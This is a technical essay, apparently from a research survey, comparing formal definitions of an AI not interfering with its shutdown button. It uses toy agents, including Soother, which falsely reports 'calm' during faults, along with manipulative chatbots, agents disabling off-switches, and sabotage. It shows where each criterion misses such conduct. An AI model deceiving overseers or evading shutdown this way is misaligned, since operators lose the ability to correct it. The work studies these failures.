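The comparison with Mute relates two programs, whereas a hyperproperty is a requirement on one system. Clarkson and Schneider discuss policies that cover several systems, such as diversity, which requires the systems to have the same function but different implementations. They point out that any such policy can be modelled as a hyperproperty of the systems' *product*. The product of T₁ and T₂ has one trace for each pair of traces t₁ from T₁ and t₂ from T₂. Each state in that trace is a pair of the states of t₁ and t₂ at the same moment.

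Soother and the careful operator form the system {n, c}, where n is the normal run and c the run with a fault, a "calm" report and no press. Mute and the careful operator also form a system with two traces. Call them m₀ (normal, silence, no press) and m₁ (fault, silence, press). The product has four traces:

- (n, m₀): both conditions are normal, and neither half has a press.
- (n, m₁): the conditions differ, so the requirement does not apply.
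- (c, m₀): the conditions differ here too.
- (c, m₁): both halves have a fault, but only m₁ has a press.

Two halves with the same condition must agree on the button at every moment. The last trace violates this requirement, so Soother fails. Candid has the trace a (fault, "alarm", press) instead of c, and the pair (a, m₁) agrees on the button.

Each paired trace can be checked on its own, so this requirement is the lift of a trace property on the product. This is consistent with the earlier proof that button noninterference is not a trace property, because a paired trace contains two runs and a log of Soother at work contains only one of them.

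### Silence is one standard among several

Soother passes with the trusting operator because this operator would not have pressed the button if the program had stayed silent either. The pass may still look wrong, since Soother hides a fault from someone who would have acted on a warning. If Candid is the reference program, Soother fails with both operators and Candid passes automatically. But choosing Candid assumes that the operator should hear about every fault. That assumption concerns whether an influence is legitimate, which is a separate question from whether it exists.

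"The agent does nothing" can mean that the agent is present but idle, or that nobody ever deployed one. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes the two because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. For example, the trusting operator may ignore the equipment only because there is an agent to watch it. Suppose that with no agent installed, this operator inspects the equipment and presses the button if there is a fault. Compared with the runs without an agent, Candid passes and Soother fails, the opposite of their results against Mute.

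A reference program may also hand over control. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can delegate to a human at every step. The proposal's baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. The same program could also serve as a standard for the button. If an operator who takes over the equipment notices and responds to its faults, always delegating leads to a press during every fault. Candid would then pass with either operator, and Soother would fail with both.

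The inequality that Soares and colleagues use in their first theorem already involves a choice of standard, because it compares a possibly manipulative action with a default action. Its two parts are that the default is worth more if no press follows and that the default makes a press more likely. They say the inequality is "not by any means a necessary or sufficient description" of manipulative actions that prevent a press. In the example, if faults occur in four runs out of ten, the trusting operator presses with probability 0 after Soother's reports, 0 after Mute's silence and 0.4 after Candid's reports. Soother's conduct therefore lowers the chance of a press if Candid supplies the default, but not if Mute does.

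The part about value causes a separate problem. If the agent loses no value by sending "calm", the default is not worth more, and the inequality fails even for a lie that prevents every press. The inequality is therefore not necessary for influencing the button, and the honest reassurance about a sub-agent already showed that it is not sufficient.

### Counterfactual runs as interventions

A counterfactual run is a run that did not happen but would have happened if something had been different. Causal models make this precise. In a structural model, each variable either gets its value from outside or has an equation that computes it from other variables. The running example has one outside variable, the condition of the equipment, and three equations:

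- report := the program's rule applied to the condition
- press := the operator's rule applied to the condition and the report
- halted := press

An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged. To find out what would have happened if Soother had sent "alarm" during a fault, we replace the first equation with report := "alarm", keep the fault, and recompute. The trusting operator then presses the button, and the program halts. This recomputed run is the counterfactual run.

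All three comparisons are interventions at different places in the model. Including every report means setting the report to each possible value in turn. Using a reference program means replacing the program's whole rule. Carey and Everitt's model allows this because an intervention can substitute a new function as well as a constant, so a program like Candid can be the reference. Changing the goal requires adding a variable for the goal and an equation that lets the report depend on it. The intervention then changes the goal and leaves the program's rule as it was.

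Tschantz and colleagues prove that this causal reading agrees with the definition from computer security. They say that X has an *effect* on Y, with Z held at some value, if two settings of X give Y different probability distributions. By their theorem, a system has interference from secret inputs to public outputs exactly when the secret inputs have an effect on the public outputs for some fixed public inputs.

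Intervening on a report is different from observing it. In every log of Candid with the operator who always inspects, the operator presses when the report is an alarm and doesn't press when it is "calm". But if we set the report to "calm" during a fault, this operator still presses. The report has no effect on whether the operator presses, and the two match only because both depend on the fault.

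Utility indifference involves a similar confusion, which is why the agent in the coin example scores building its button-pressing arm at 10. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this. Suppose the agent scored its plans with the button set to "unpressed" by intervention. The coin would still be fair, so building the arm would score 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching the toss. Carey and Everitt analyse a method of this kind, causal indifference, which scores a plan once with the instruction set to "shut down" and once with it set to "continue", so the agent gains nothing by changing which instruction it gets.

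Carey and Everitt also use interventions that change the human. They call an agent non-obstructive if the human does at least as well with it as under shutdown, even after specified changes to what the human wants and how the human behaves. One version of their chatbot manipulates its user and disobeys the instruction it receives, but it works out what the user really wants and shuts down when it should. For a user who only wants to be obeyed, this chatbot scores −1, while shutting down scores 0. The test compares the agent's run with a shutdown by how much each benefits the human. It requires the human's utility function, and it does not show whether the agent changed the button press.

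### What must stay the same

Two runs count as the same situation if everything the agent cannot affect is the same in both. In the example, this means the equipment's condition and the operator's rule. Comparing Candid's run during a fault with Mute's run in normal conditions would make the operator's response to the fault look like the agent's influence. If a trusting operator received Soother's reports and a careful one received none from Mute, the comparison could not separate the effect of the reports from the effect of the operator.

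Holding too much fixed across the compared runs hides influence. Soother's "calm" report influences the careful operator by making an inspection seem unnecessary. Suppose an analyst compared only runs that agree on whether the operator inspected. During a fault, the operator inspects in Mute's run but not in Soother's, so the analyst would never compare the two, and Soother would pass. The comparison has to let the inspection vary because it is part of how the report affects the button.

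An agent can also influence the button by changing the condition of the equipment. The formula for reactive noninterference requires two runs to agree on the button until their conditions differ. This works if faults come from outside. But suppose an agent damages the equipment in one run, and the operator then presses the button. The conditions differed before the button did, so the formula permits the button to differ, even though the agent caused both differences. For such an agent, we should compare runs with the same starting condition and the same later outside events, without requiring them to match on any condition the agent can change. An agent that repairs a fault before the operator notices it will then count as preventing a press. This correctly describes the agent's influence, even if the repair is welcome.

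The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. Tschantz and colleagues studied how Google uses visitors' information to select advertisements. As outside researchers, they could not hold the advertisers' inputs to Google fixed, so they treated Google and its advertisers as one system. An effect in that system need not mean interference inside Google, because Google might pass a visitor's details to an advertiser, who then sends Google something different. An agent could influence its operator in a similar way, by writing to a colleague who then advises against pressing the button. The agent passes the test if the comparison holds the colleague's advice fixed as an outside condition, but fails if the colleague is counted as part of the system.

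### Baselines in impact measures

Researchers who study side effects have faced the same choice and have tested several answers. An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world more than a task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state),

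where d measures how far the two states differ and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines, using small grid worlds in which a simulated agent moves from square to square.

The *starting state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It leads to interference, because the agent is also penalized for changes it did not make. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Two of the three ways of measuring d led the agent to take the dish off the belt so that the customer could not eat it. This baseline would count every press of the shutdown button as damage, since the button starts unpressed, so an agent could avoid the penalty by preventing presses.

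The *inaction* baseline, which corresponds to the comparison with Mute, is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The agent is no longer penalized for what other people do, but it may undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Under several versions of the measure, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A reporting agent with a trusting operator could do something similar. It could send a true alarm and then withdraw it before the operator acted, because the operator would not have pressed the button if the agent had stayed silent.

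At each step, the *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it to stop offsetting. The agent is penalized for each change only once, so it has no reason to reverse the change later. But comparing single steps misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which predicts what would follow from each of the two states if the agent did nothing further, and compares the predictions.

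Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within its first two steps. The measure counts how long the agent can stay on, with the weight of each step shrinking by a factor of γ, so staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). With their usual value of γ = 0.996, that is 250. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch at the next, so waiting is worth 249. A one-step comparison therefore puts the impact of disabling the switch at 1, while a comparison with shutting down puts it at 250.

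Rollouts solve only part of the problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more serious example, in which a car has accelerated and will run a red light by default, so the baseline gives it no incentive to brake. Similarly, a reporting agent could send "calm" in the morning, and the careful operator would then stop inspecting for the day. If a fault then develops and the agent stays silent, the operator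 remains reassured, but a stepwise comparison shows no influence from that silence. A comparison with Mute from the start of the day would count the missing button press as influence.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard because it is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent compared with that outcome receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues consider it an open problem to design safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control. In reply to a related objection, Vika says that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and is meant to avoid blaming the agent for effects it did not cause. This applies to the button too, because Mute can serve as a reference without being a good program. But it does not settle which default to use. Krakovna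 and colleagues say in their 2020 paper that this is often unclear, and leave the question to later work.

Turner and colleagues explain the differences by the assumptions about the world behind each baseline. The starting state is a sensible baseline if people have already arranged things as they want them. Inaction from the start is sensible if processes already under way will arrange things that way. Stepwise inaction is sensible if those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as the people around it would.

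Whether an agent disables its off-switch depends on more than the choice of baseline. Turner and colleagues tested seven agents in a grid world where reaching the goal required disabling the switch, and only two left it alone. Both used rollouts from an inaction baseline, one stepwise and one from the start, and both were penalized for any change in what they could achieve. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, because staying on is not a loss. An agent with the starting state baseline also disabled it unless the penalty was very large. But when Krakovna and colleagues ran the same environment for their 2018 paper, every penalty with that baseline kept the agent from disabling the switch. They think this is probably because disabling it is irreversible.

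Vika proposes going back to inaction from the start and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting, by rewarding every state in which the task remains done. The agent then has a reason to keep the vase safe. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new incentive to avoid shutdown, since it goes on collecting reward after it has finished the task.

Newer work on language models still leaves the choice of baseline to the designer. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), several weaker overseers score each action that a stronger agent proposes. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a baseline action, such as deferring to a human or doing nothing. The method raises the weight of the penalty after harmful outcomes and lowers it after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm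 near a chosen target. Overman and Bayati prove that with a large enough weight the agent always takes the baseline action, so the guarantee depends on that action being safe. Silence could be a safe baseline for an agent that reports to the careful operator, because it prompts an inspection, but with the trusting operator it leaves the machine running during a fault.

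## Manipulation and the influence an operator needs

An agent that runs a machine can usually also damage it. Suppose the agent overheats the machine, and the operator sees the thermometer and presses the button. The button has served its purpose, which Soares and colleagues describe as letting the programmers shut the system down when it behaves badly. But this arrangement violates button noninterference, because the operator presses the button in a run where the agent overheats the machine and not in a run with the same outside conditions where the agent keeps it cool.

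### Only a blind operator meets the strict requirement

To see how general the problem is, write the operator's rule as

press = r(c, b),

where c stands for the outside conditions and b for everything the agent does, including its effects on the machine. If the comparison covers every way the agent could behave, button noninterference requires r(c, b) = r(c, b′) for every c and every pair b and b′. The rule may then use c but not b. Such an operator can press the button during a thunderstorm, every day at noon, always or never, but not because of anything the agent has done. The operator who always inspects the equipment passed this comparison earlier only because the agent in that example could do nothing except send reports. Once the agent can cause faults, this operator fails too.

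Narrowing the comparison to a reference program that sits idle doesn't remove the difficulty, because an agent that overheats the machine still causes a press that the idle program would not have caused. Forbidding only the prevention of presses would allow this. But it would also forbid an agent from cooling an overheating machine, because the idle program would have let the heat build up until the operator pressed the button. Any usable requirement has to permit some influence on the press and forbid only manipulation, meaning influence of a kind the operator should not be subject to.

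Computer security has the same difficulty with secrets. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic point out in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* that noninterference is too strong for real systems, which reveal a little secret information in normal use. For example, a login program that rejects a wrong password reveals that the password is something else. Designers accept this flow and try to prevent others. For the button, one can sort influence by its route, by the judgement it leaves the operator with, or by the agent's reason for exerting it.

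### Influence through an approved channel

Rushby studies policies that restrict the routes influence may take, using the example of a device that encrypts messages for a network. Plain text enters on one side, called Red, and messages leave on the other, called Black. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, but the address goes through a bypass because the network's switches have to read it. The designer wants Red to influence Black only through the encryption unit or the bypass. Noninterference from Red to Black would be too strict, since Black could then send nothing that depends on the messages. Permitting Red to influence Black by any route would be too lax, because the text could pass through unencrypted. Rushby calls the designer's policy intransitive because Red may influence the bypass and the bypass may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly.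 He credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory definition.

For the button, suppose a desk receives the agent's reports, checks that each is on an approved form and delivers it to the operator. Rushby uses the word "domain" for a party that issues commands, and here we need four:

- F, the agent when it files a report
- E, the agent when it does anything else
- D, the desk
- B, the button, whose only command reads whether it is down

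The policy permits F to influence D and D to influence B, written F ⇝ D and D ⇝ B, and no other influence between domains. The operator's decision rule is part of the mechanism between the desk and the button.

Plain noninterference deletes every command from a domain that may not influence the observer directly, then requires that the observer see no difference. Haigh and Young's version keeps a command if a permitted chain of later commands leads from it to the observer. Rushby defines this with two functions that work through a sequence of commands from its end. The first, *sources*, collects the domains from which such a chain starts. For an observer v, a command a, and the commands α that follow it:

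- sources(no commands, v) = {v}
- sources(a followed by α, v) adds the domain of a to sources(α, v) if that domain may influence some member of sources(α, v), and otherwise leaves the set unchanged

The second function, *ipurge*, keeps a command if its domain is in the set at that point and otherwise deletes it. The system is secure if, for every sequence α, any command that v issues next gives the same output after α as after ipurge(α, v).

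In the sequence f₁, e, d, f₂, the agent files a report (f₁) and does something else (e), the desk makes a delivery (d), and the agent files another report (f₂). With the button as observer, ipurge starts with the set {B} and works backwards. It deletes f₂ because F may not influence B directly and no delivery follows. It keeps d because D ⇝ B, and adds D to the set. It deletes e because E may influence neither B nor D, and keeps f₁ because F ⇝ D. The button must therefore be in the same position after f₁, e, d, f₂ as after f₁, d. Plain noninterference would also delete f₁, and so compare the full sequence with a run in which the desk had nothing to deliver.

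If e is cutting the wire to the button or threatening the operator by telephone, and it changes whether the button is down, the two sequences give different results and the system fails this definition. The split between F and E matters because, if the agent were a single domain with permission to influence the desk, ipurge would keep the telephone threat whenever a delivery followed it, and the definition would permit the threat as if it were a report.

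But suppose f₁ is a false "calm" during a fault. The definition holds f₁ fixed, so it never compares this run with one in which the agent filed something else. Soother and Candid both pass with every operator. The encryption device has the same gap. If the Red side copied the body of a message into the address field, the text would leave unencrypted through the bypass, and the policy about routes would still hold. Rushby acknowledges in a footnote that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. For the button, that problem is deciding which reports the desk should let through.

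### Who controls what is let through

*Declassification* marks the points in a program where secret information may become public. In the small language that Myers and colleagues use, declassify(z) has the same value as z, but the result counts as public. Everything not marked must still satisfy noninterference. An attacker may, however, gain control of a marked point. In the program "if x, then publish declassify(z)", an attacker who can set x controls whether the secret is published, and one who can overwrite z controls which secret is published.

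*Robust declassification* forbids both. Let c[a] be a trusted program c with a gap that an attacker fills with code a, and let M₁ and M₂ be two possible contents of memory. Leaving aside programs that never finish, the requirement is that for all M₁, M₂, a and a′,

if c[a] looks the same to the attacker from M₁ and M₂, then so does c[a′].

An attacker who interferes thus learns no more than one who only watches. Myers and colleagues illustrate a violation with a password checker that someone misuses to learn about another secret. The program compares that secret, instead of the stored password, with a guess the attacker controls. Suppose the secret is 2 in one memory and 3 in the other. A guess of 0 fails in both, so the attacker can't tell them apart, but a guess of 2 succeeds only in the first, so the attacker can. They add that a typical model of intransitive noninterference would accept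 this program as secure, because the information leaves through an approved channel.

The definition compares two memories under two attacks, which makes four runs. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden) therefore formulates robust declassification as a 4-safety hyperproperty. Even though the requirement now permits some influence, one still cannot tell from a single log whether a system meets it.

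Applied to the button, robustness would mean that the agent controls neither what the operator learns about the equipment nor whether the operator learns it. A gauge wired directly to the operator's desk could meet this condition. Soother's and Candid's reports don't, because each agent chooses its words. Robustness excludes misleading reports by excluding every report whose content the agent controls. This design is reasonable where a gauge is enough, but it doesn't help an operator who needs the agent's own account of something no gauge measures, such as why it changed its plan.

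To rely on such an account, the operator has to treat information from an untrusted source as trustworthy. Security researchers call this *endorsement*. It fits the button better than declassification does, because the concern is whether the agent can corrupt a decision, not whether it can read a secret. Myers and colleagues define a weaker requirement, *qualified robustness*, for programs that contain endorsements. The test is to suppose that each endorsed value could be anything and check whether the attacker can still gain something by other means. In their example, a shop sells secrets and lets the customer choose which one to buy. The shop doesn't mind which secret it releases as long as the customer pays.

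Qualified robustness treats the endorsed value as arbitrary, so it ignores whether the report is "calm" or "alarm". The operator cares which it is, and a lie changes exactly that value. Qualified robustness does rule out an agent that controls *when* the operator relies on the report. Myers and colleagues reject a program in which the attacker decides whether an endorsement takes place, and a setup in which the agent could switch its operator from inspecting to trusting would fail for the same reason.

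Cecchetti and colleagues add a rule, *transparent endorsement*, which forbids a program from accepting a value that depends on secrets its provider could not have seen. In their example of a sealed-bid auction, Alice submits her bid first. Bob cannot read it, but without the rule he can submit "Alice's bid plus 1", so he always wins by the smallest margin. An operator could need this protection too. Suppose the operator writes down a private estimate of the temperature, compares it with the agent's report and inspects the machine only if they differ. If the agent can file "whatever the operator wrote", the two always agree and the operator never inspects. Transparent endorsement excludes that report but not Soother's "calm", which uses no secret.

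Requiring approved reports to be true would exclude Soother, but a true report can still mislead through what it leaves out. An agent could truthfully report a normal temperature without mentioning that the pressure is climbing. We can only explain what is wrong with that report by looking at how it affects the operator's judgement.

### Influence that leaves the operator's judgement intact

Carey and Everitt judge influence by whether the human still asks for shutdown when it is needed. In their notation, H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 that the agent and any agents it has built shut down, and U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. U<sub>S=0</sub> is the utility the human would have had if the agent had shut down. An agent's policy, the rule by which it acts, is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

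- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If an intervention sets the request to "shut down", the agent always does.
- Vigilance: whenever E[U | info] < E[U<sub>S=0</sub> | info], the human chooses H = 0. Here "info" is what the human knows when deciding. The agent has to ensure that this holds with probability 1.
- Caution: E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down would do no harm on average.

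The intervention in the first condition is important because a chatbot might charm its user into never making a request, even though it would ignore one. That chatbot would satisfy the weaker condition that no actual request is ignored, since there are none. It would fail obedience, which also covers what the chatbot would do if the user made a request.

Caution also rules out avoiding shutdown by making it harmful. Suppose an agent rewires a plant so that switching the agent off would flood the building. The human's utility is now −5 if the agent keeps running and −20 if it is shut down, so a vigilant human leaves it running. The agent has avoided shutdown without deceiving anyone, but it fails the caution requirement because E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] = −20.

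Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6 states that a shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. The proof considers each of the human's possible states of information separately. If continuing would be worse than shutdown, the human requests shutdown (by vigilance) and the system shuts down (by obedience), so the human gets the expected utility of shutdown. In every other state, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. Averaging over the states gives E[U] ≥ E[U<sub>S=0</sub>], and the right-hand side is at least 0 by caution.

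Carey and Everitt use their chatbot example to show why they want more than benefit. The version they call respect-obey is shutdown instructable. It leaves the user's decision alone and follows it, giving the user an expected utility of 1/2. Manipulate-invert, the chatbot mentioned earlier, manipulates and disobeys its user but still shuts down when it should. They call it *shutdown aligned* for that reason, but it is not obedient, and it fails a user who only wants to be obeyed.

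Theorem 14 generalizes this to non-obstruction, the test that changes the human and compares the outcome with shutdown. It states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that keeps a vigilant human vigilant. The forward direction holds because the argument of Proposition 6 still works after the change. For the converse, Carey and Everitt take an agent with some lapse, however rare, and construct a human who loses α each time it happens. A large enough α pushes the expected utility below that of shutdown. The conditions therefore demand probability 1, since even an agent that disobeys once in a million runs obstructs a human who cares enough about that run.

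### What a vigilant operator may not know

To apply the definition to the running example, suppose a normal run is worth 1 to the operator, a run through a fault −10 and a halted machine 0. The trusting operator, who presses the button only after "alarm", is on duty with Soother and is only ever told "calm".

If faults occur in four runs out of ten, the expected utility of carrying on after "calm" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4. Shutdown would give 0, so a vigilant operator would press the button every time. Soother fails because the trusting operator never presses it. The calculation uses Soother's actual policy, so hearing "calm" doesn't change the probability of a fault. Candid passes with the trusting operator because that operator presses the button during every fault.

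If faults occur in one run out of a hundred, the expected utility of carrying on after "calm" becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89. Given what the operator knows, carrying on is better than shutdown, so not pressing is vigilant. Soother also halts on every press and does no harm by halting, so it meets all three conditions even though it hides every fault. This conclusion changes when faults occur in one run out of eleven.

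Proposition 6 still holds, since 0.89 is above 0. But with Candid the operator would get 0.99, and would have pressed the button in the runs where it mattered. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. In this example, that is true only of shutdowns the operator already has sufficient reason to request. Vigilance takes the operator's information as given, but the agent can influence the operator by deciding what that information is. One fix would be to calculate vigilance from what the operator would have known if the agent had reported as Candid does, but then we would again have to choose a reference program.

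The condition is also one-sided, because a human may request shutdown more often than necessary and still be vigilant. An operator who presses the button whatever happens is perfectly vigilant, although this is one of the blind operators that strict noninterference allows. An agent that frightened its operator into pressing needlessly would not violate the condition.

Carey and Everitt concede that an agent can manipulate people about things other than shutdown, by influencing their mood, their preferences or the other instructions they give, as long as it does enough good for the human to want it to continue. Their example is an agent that cures cancer and manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. They add that an agent may even manipulate the human into being vigilant.

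Carey and Everitt also concede that vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, U. They propose an algorithm that maximises a task reward subject to the three conditions, and it provably yields a shutdown instructable policy whenever one exists. But the button is there in case the programmers have got the utility function wrong, and anyone who could write down U for this algorithm could instead build an agent that maximises U and would have much less need of a button. Carey and Everitt therefore treat the definition as a target for methods that need less knowledge, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human or training the agent to explain its consequences. They expect some existing methods not to ensure vigilance with probability 1.

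Finally, shutdown instructability is a property of an agent and a human together. Soother and the trusting operator have it when faults are rare. Soother and an operator who reads a pressure gauge but ignores it do not, even though Soother's code is the same, because this operator has information that calls for pressing the button and doesn't act on it. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to certify a program before knowing who will use it, but the earlier comparisons of Candid and Soother also depended on the operator.

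### Influence, incentive and intent

Soares and colleagues' desiderata and Thornley's ban on *trying* concern the agent's reasons, not whether the press changes. Influence, incentive and intention need not occur together. An agent *influences* the press if its acts make a difference to it. It has an *incentive* to do so if that would further its own goals. It *intends* to do so if it acts for that purpose.

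Thornley describes a state in which the agent can choose Leave, Prevent or Cause. With Leave, humans keep full control of the button, and the chance of a press is g. Prevent lowers the chance to f, and Cause raises it to h. These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so if the agent cuts a wire that it wrongly believes leads to the button, it has chosen Prevent, even though the real chance of a press has not changed.

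By his First Theorem, if an agent prefers what it expects without a button press to what it expects with one, it will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent with the opposite preference will choose Cause. Thorstad counts six assumptions behind the theorem. One is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the theorem deny this. A designer who took that approach would have to define tampering, which again requires saying which influence is the wrong kind.

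Soares and colleagues want to remove the incentive instead of blocking its effects. They write that if a toaster burns the bread, you shouldn't fix it by adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil. They object to penalties because the agent will look for a way around them. The same objection counts against relying on the desk and its approved forms, though it is weaker if the agent has no reason to look for a way around them.

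### How indifference removes the incentive

Utility indifference aims to produce such an agent. Soares and colleagues give the agent its normal utility U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button, and U<sub>S</sub> + f(a) if somebody does, where a is the agent's first action and

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a].

The first term compensates the agent for what it loses through a press, and the second removes whatever it would gain from one. The expected utility is then E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] whether or not the button is pressed, so this is the action's score, and it doesn't depend on the chance of a press. In the earlier worked example, the default action now scores 10 and the manipulative one 9, however they affect that chance.

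The agent scores its actions only by the runs without a press, so it still has an incentive to influence which runs contain one. That is why it built the arm in the coin example. The same incentive can also lead it to prevent presses. Suppose someone has already built a device that presses the button on heads, the outcome worth 10. If the agent leaves the device in place, the only runs without a press are those with tails, so this choice scores 0. Removing the device scores 5, so the agent removes it. Soares and colleagues warn that if humans were inclined to shut the agent down after what it regards as very good news, it would have an incentive to modify the humans.

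Utility indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep its creations under control. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy building machinery. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button, but it won't accept any inconvenience to do so. If the machines fail to stop after a press, U<sub>S</sub> falls, but f(a) rises by the same amount and cancels the loss.

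Causal indifference, which sets the request by intervention, corrects both faults. In Carey and Everitt's version, with H = 1 for "continue", the agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[R<sub>N</sub> | do(H = 1)] + E[R<sub>S</sub> | do(H = 0)],

where R<sub>N</sub> is the reward for its task and R<sub>S</sub> is a penalty for failing to shut down. The agent plans for both requests, so it has a reason to build machines that stop. It also gains nothing from removing the device that presses the button on heads. In effect, the agent plans as though its actions had no influence on the request.

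They do have influence, and the agent has no reason to avoid it. Suppose sending an alarm creates paperwork that lowers the agent's score by 0.1, while sending "calm" has no penalty. With the request set to "continue", "calm" scores 0.1 more than the alarm. With it set to "shut down", the agent stops either way, and "calm" scores no worse. The agent therefore sends "calm" during every fault, as Soother does, even though it has no interest in whether the operator presses the button.

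Carey and Everitt give a model in which both methods fail in this way. The human wants the agent to shut down half the time and, unless manipulated, requests shutdown exactly when they want it. A manipulated human may fail to ask. Manipulation also earns the agent an arbitrarily small reward γ, so agents with either kind of indifference manipulate the human and then obey whatever request arrives. The human's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutdown would give 0. Propositions 16 and 17, the positive results for the two methods, rule out such cases by assuming that an indifferent agent's best policy leaves the human vigilant. Whether it does depends on what else the agent gains from misinforming people.

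The criteria thus divide the cases differently. The table covers a trusting operator during a fault and assumes that the agent halts on every press. "Changes the press" compares the act with the other report the agent could have sent or, in the case of the wire, with leaving it alone. Common faults occur in four runs out of ten, and rare faults in one out of a hundred.

| Act | Changes the press | Keeps to the approved channel | Operator stays vigilant | Agent tries to change the press |
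|---|---|---|---|---|
| "alarm" because there is a fault | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "calm" to escape shutdown, faults common | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "calm" to save paperwork, faults common | yes | yes | no | no |
| "calm" to escape shutdown, faults rare | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| cuts the wrong wire to escape shutdown, then reports the fault | no | yes | yes | yes |

Cutting the wire in the last row counts as keeping to the channel because intransitive noninterference concerns effects on the button, and this cut has none. A harmful influence passes the test of intent in the third row, and an intentional lie passes the test of the operator's judgement in the fourth. An engineer who cares about the outcome will worry more about the third row, while one who wants to predict the agent's later behaviour will worry more about the fourth and fifth.

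Intent is also harder to establish from outside. Carey and Everitt defend their behavioural definition partly by arguing that it is easier to test, since it requires neither access to the agent's internals nor the assumption that the agent maximises utility. They say that formalising corrigibility directly would probably require a formal account of intent, because the original wording forbids *attempts* to manipulate or deceive.

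### Agents that ask to be shut down

In the first row of the table, the agent does what an operator would hope for and causes a press, which a rule against causing presses seems to forbid. Thorstad drops that rule because he does not assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. He keeps the ban on trying to prevent shutdown requests, but only in circumstances C, since different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different situations. He takes C to be the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, because he is examining arguments that AI could destroy humanity's future.

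That reason works for Candid's alarm, but the ban on causing presses was meant to stop a different kind of agent, one that values shutdown too highly and does deliberate damage so that its programmers will press the button. Thorstad's ban on preventing requests doesn't forbid this sabotage. His requirement that agents otherwise pursue their goals competently might, if wrecking things is incompetent by the standard of the agent's other goals, but it may be quite competent for an agent that would rather be off. Restoring the ban in Thornley's form, with the word "try", would forbid the sabotage and still allow a program like Candid, which reports every fault without any aim regarding the button. But it would also forbid an agent that notices its own plan is dangerous from raising the alarm in order to be stopped. To permit that alarm and forbid the sabotage, one has to distinguish causing a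 press by informing the operator from causing it by doing harm, which is a distinction between routes of influence.

Limiting the rule to C also leaves an agent free, outside those circumstances, to try to prevent requests by any means that its other goals allow, including deception. Thorstad sets aside the older ban on manipulating and deceiving programmers as beyond the scope of his discussion. It is also hard to tell from the record of a run whether the run fell within C. If the operator pressed the button in time, there was no catastrophe, and whether there would have been one otherwise depends on a run that did not take place.

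## Operators who choose, vary or act by chance

Every operator in the example has so far followed a fixed rule, always making the same decision given the same equipment and report. Under such a rule, non-influence means the decision is the same whichever report the agent sends. Real people are less consistent. They get tired, learn to distrust an agent that has misled them, and may respond to only nine alarms out of ten.

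An analyst who doesn't know the operator's rule may assume nothing about it and let the operator press or not press after any report. This is cautious for the stopping requirement, because a proof that covers every possible press also covers the presses a particular operator makes. It is not cautious for non-influence. The formula that compares two traces then rejects every program that only sends reports and obeys the button, while a well-known weaker requirement accepts every such program.

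### An operator who may do anything

Suppose there is a fault and the agent can report "alarm" or "calm". If the operator can either press the button or not after each report, four traces are possible. Two of them, a and c, come from Candid's and Soother's runs.

| Trace | Report | Button |
|---|---|---|
| a | "alarm" | pressed |
| a′ | "alarm" | unpressed |
| c | "calm" | unpressed |
| c′ | "calm" | pressed |

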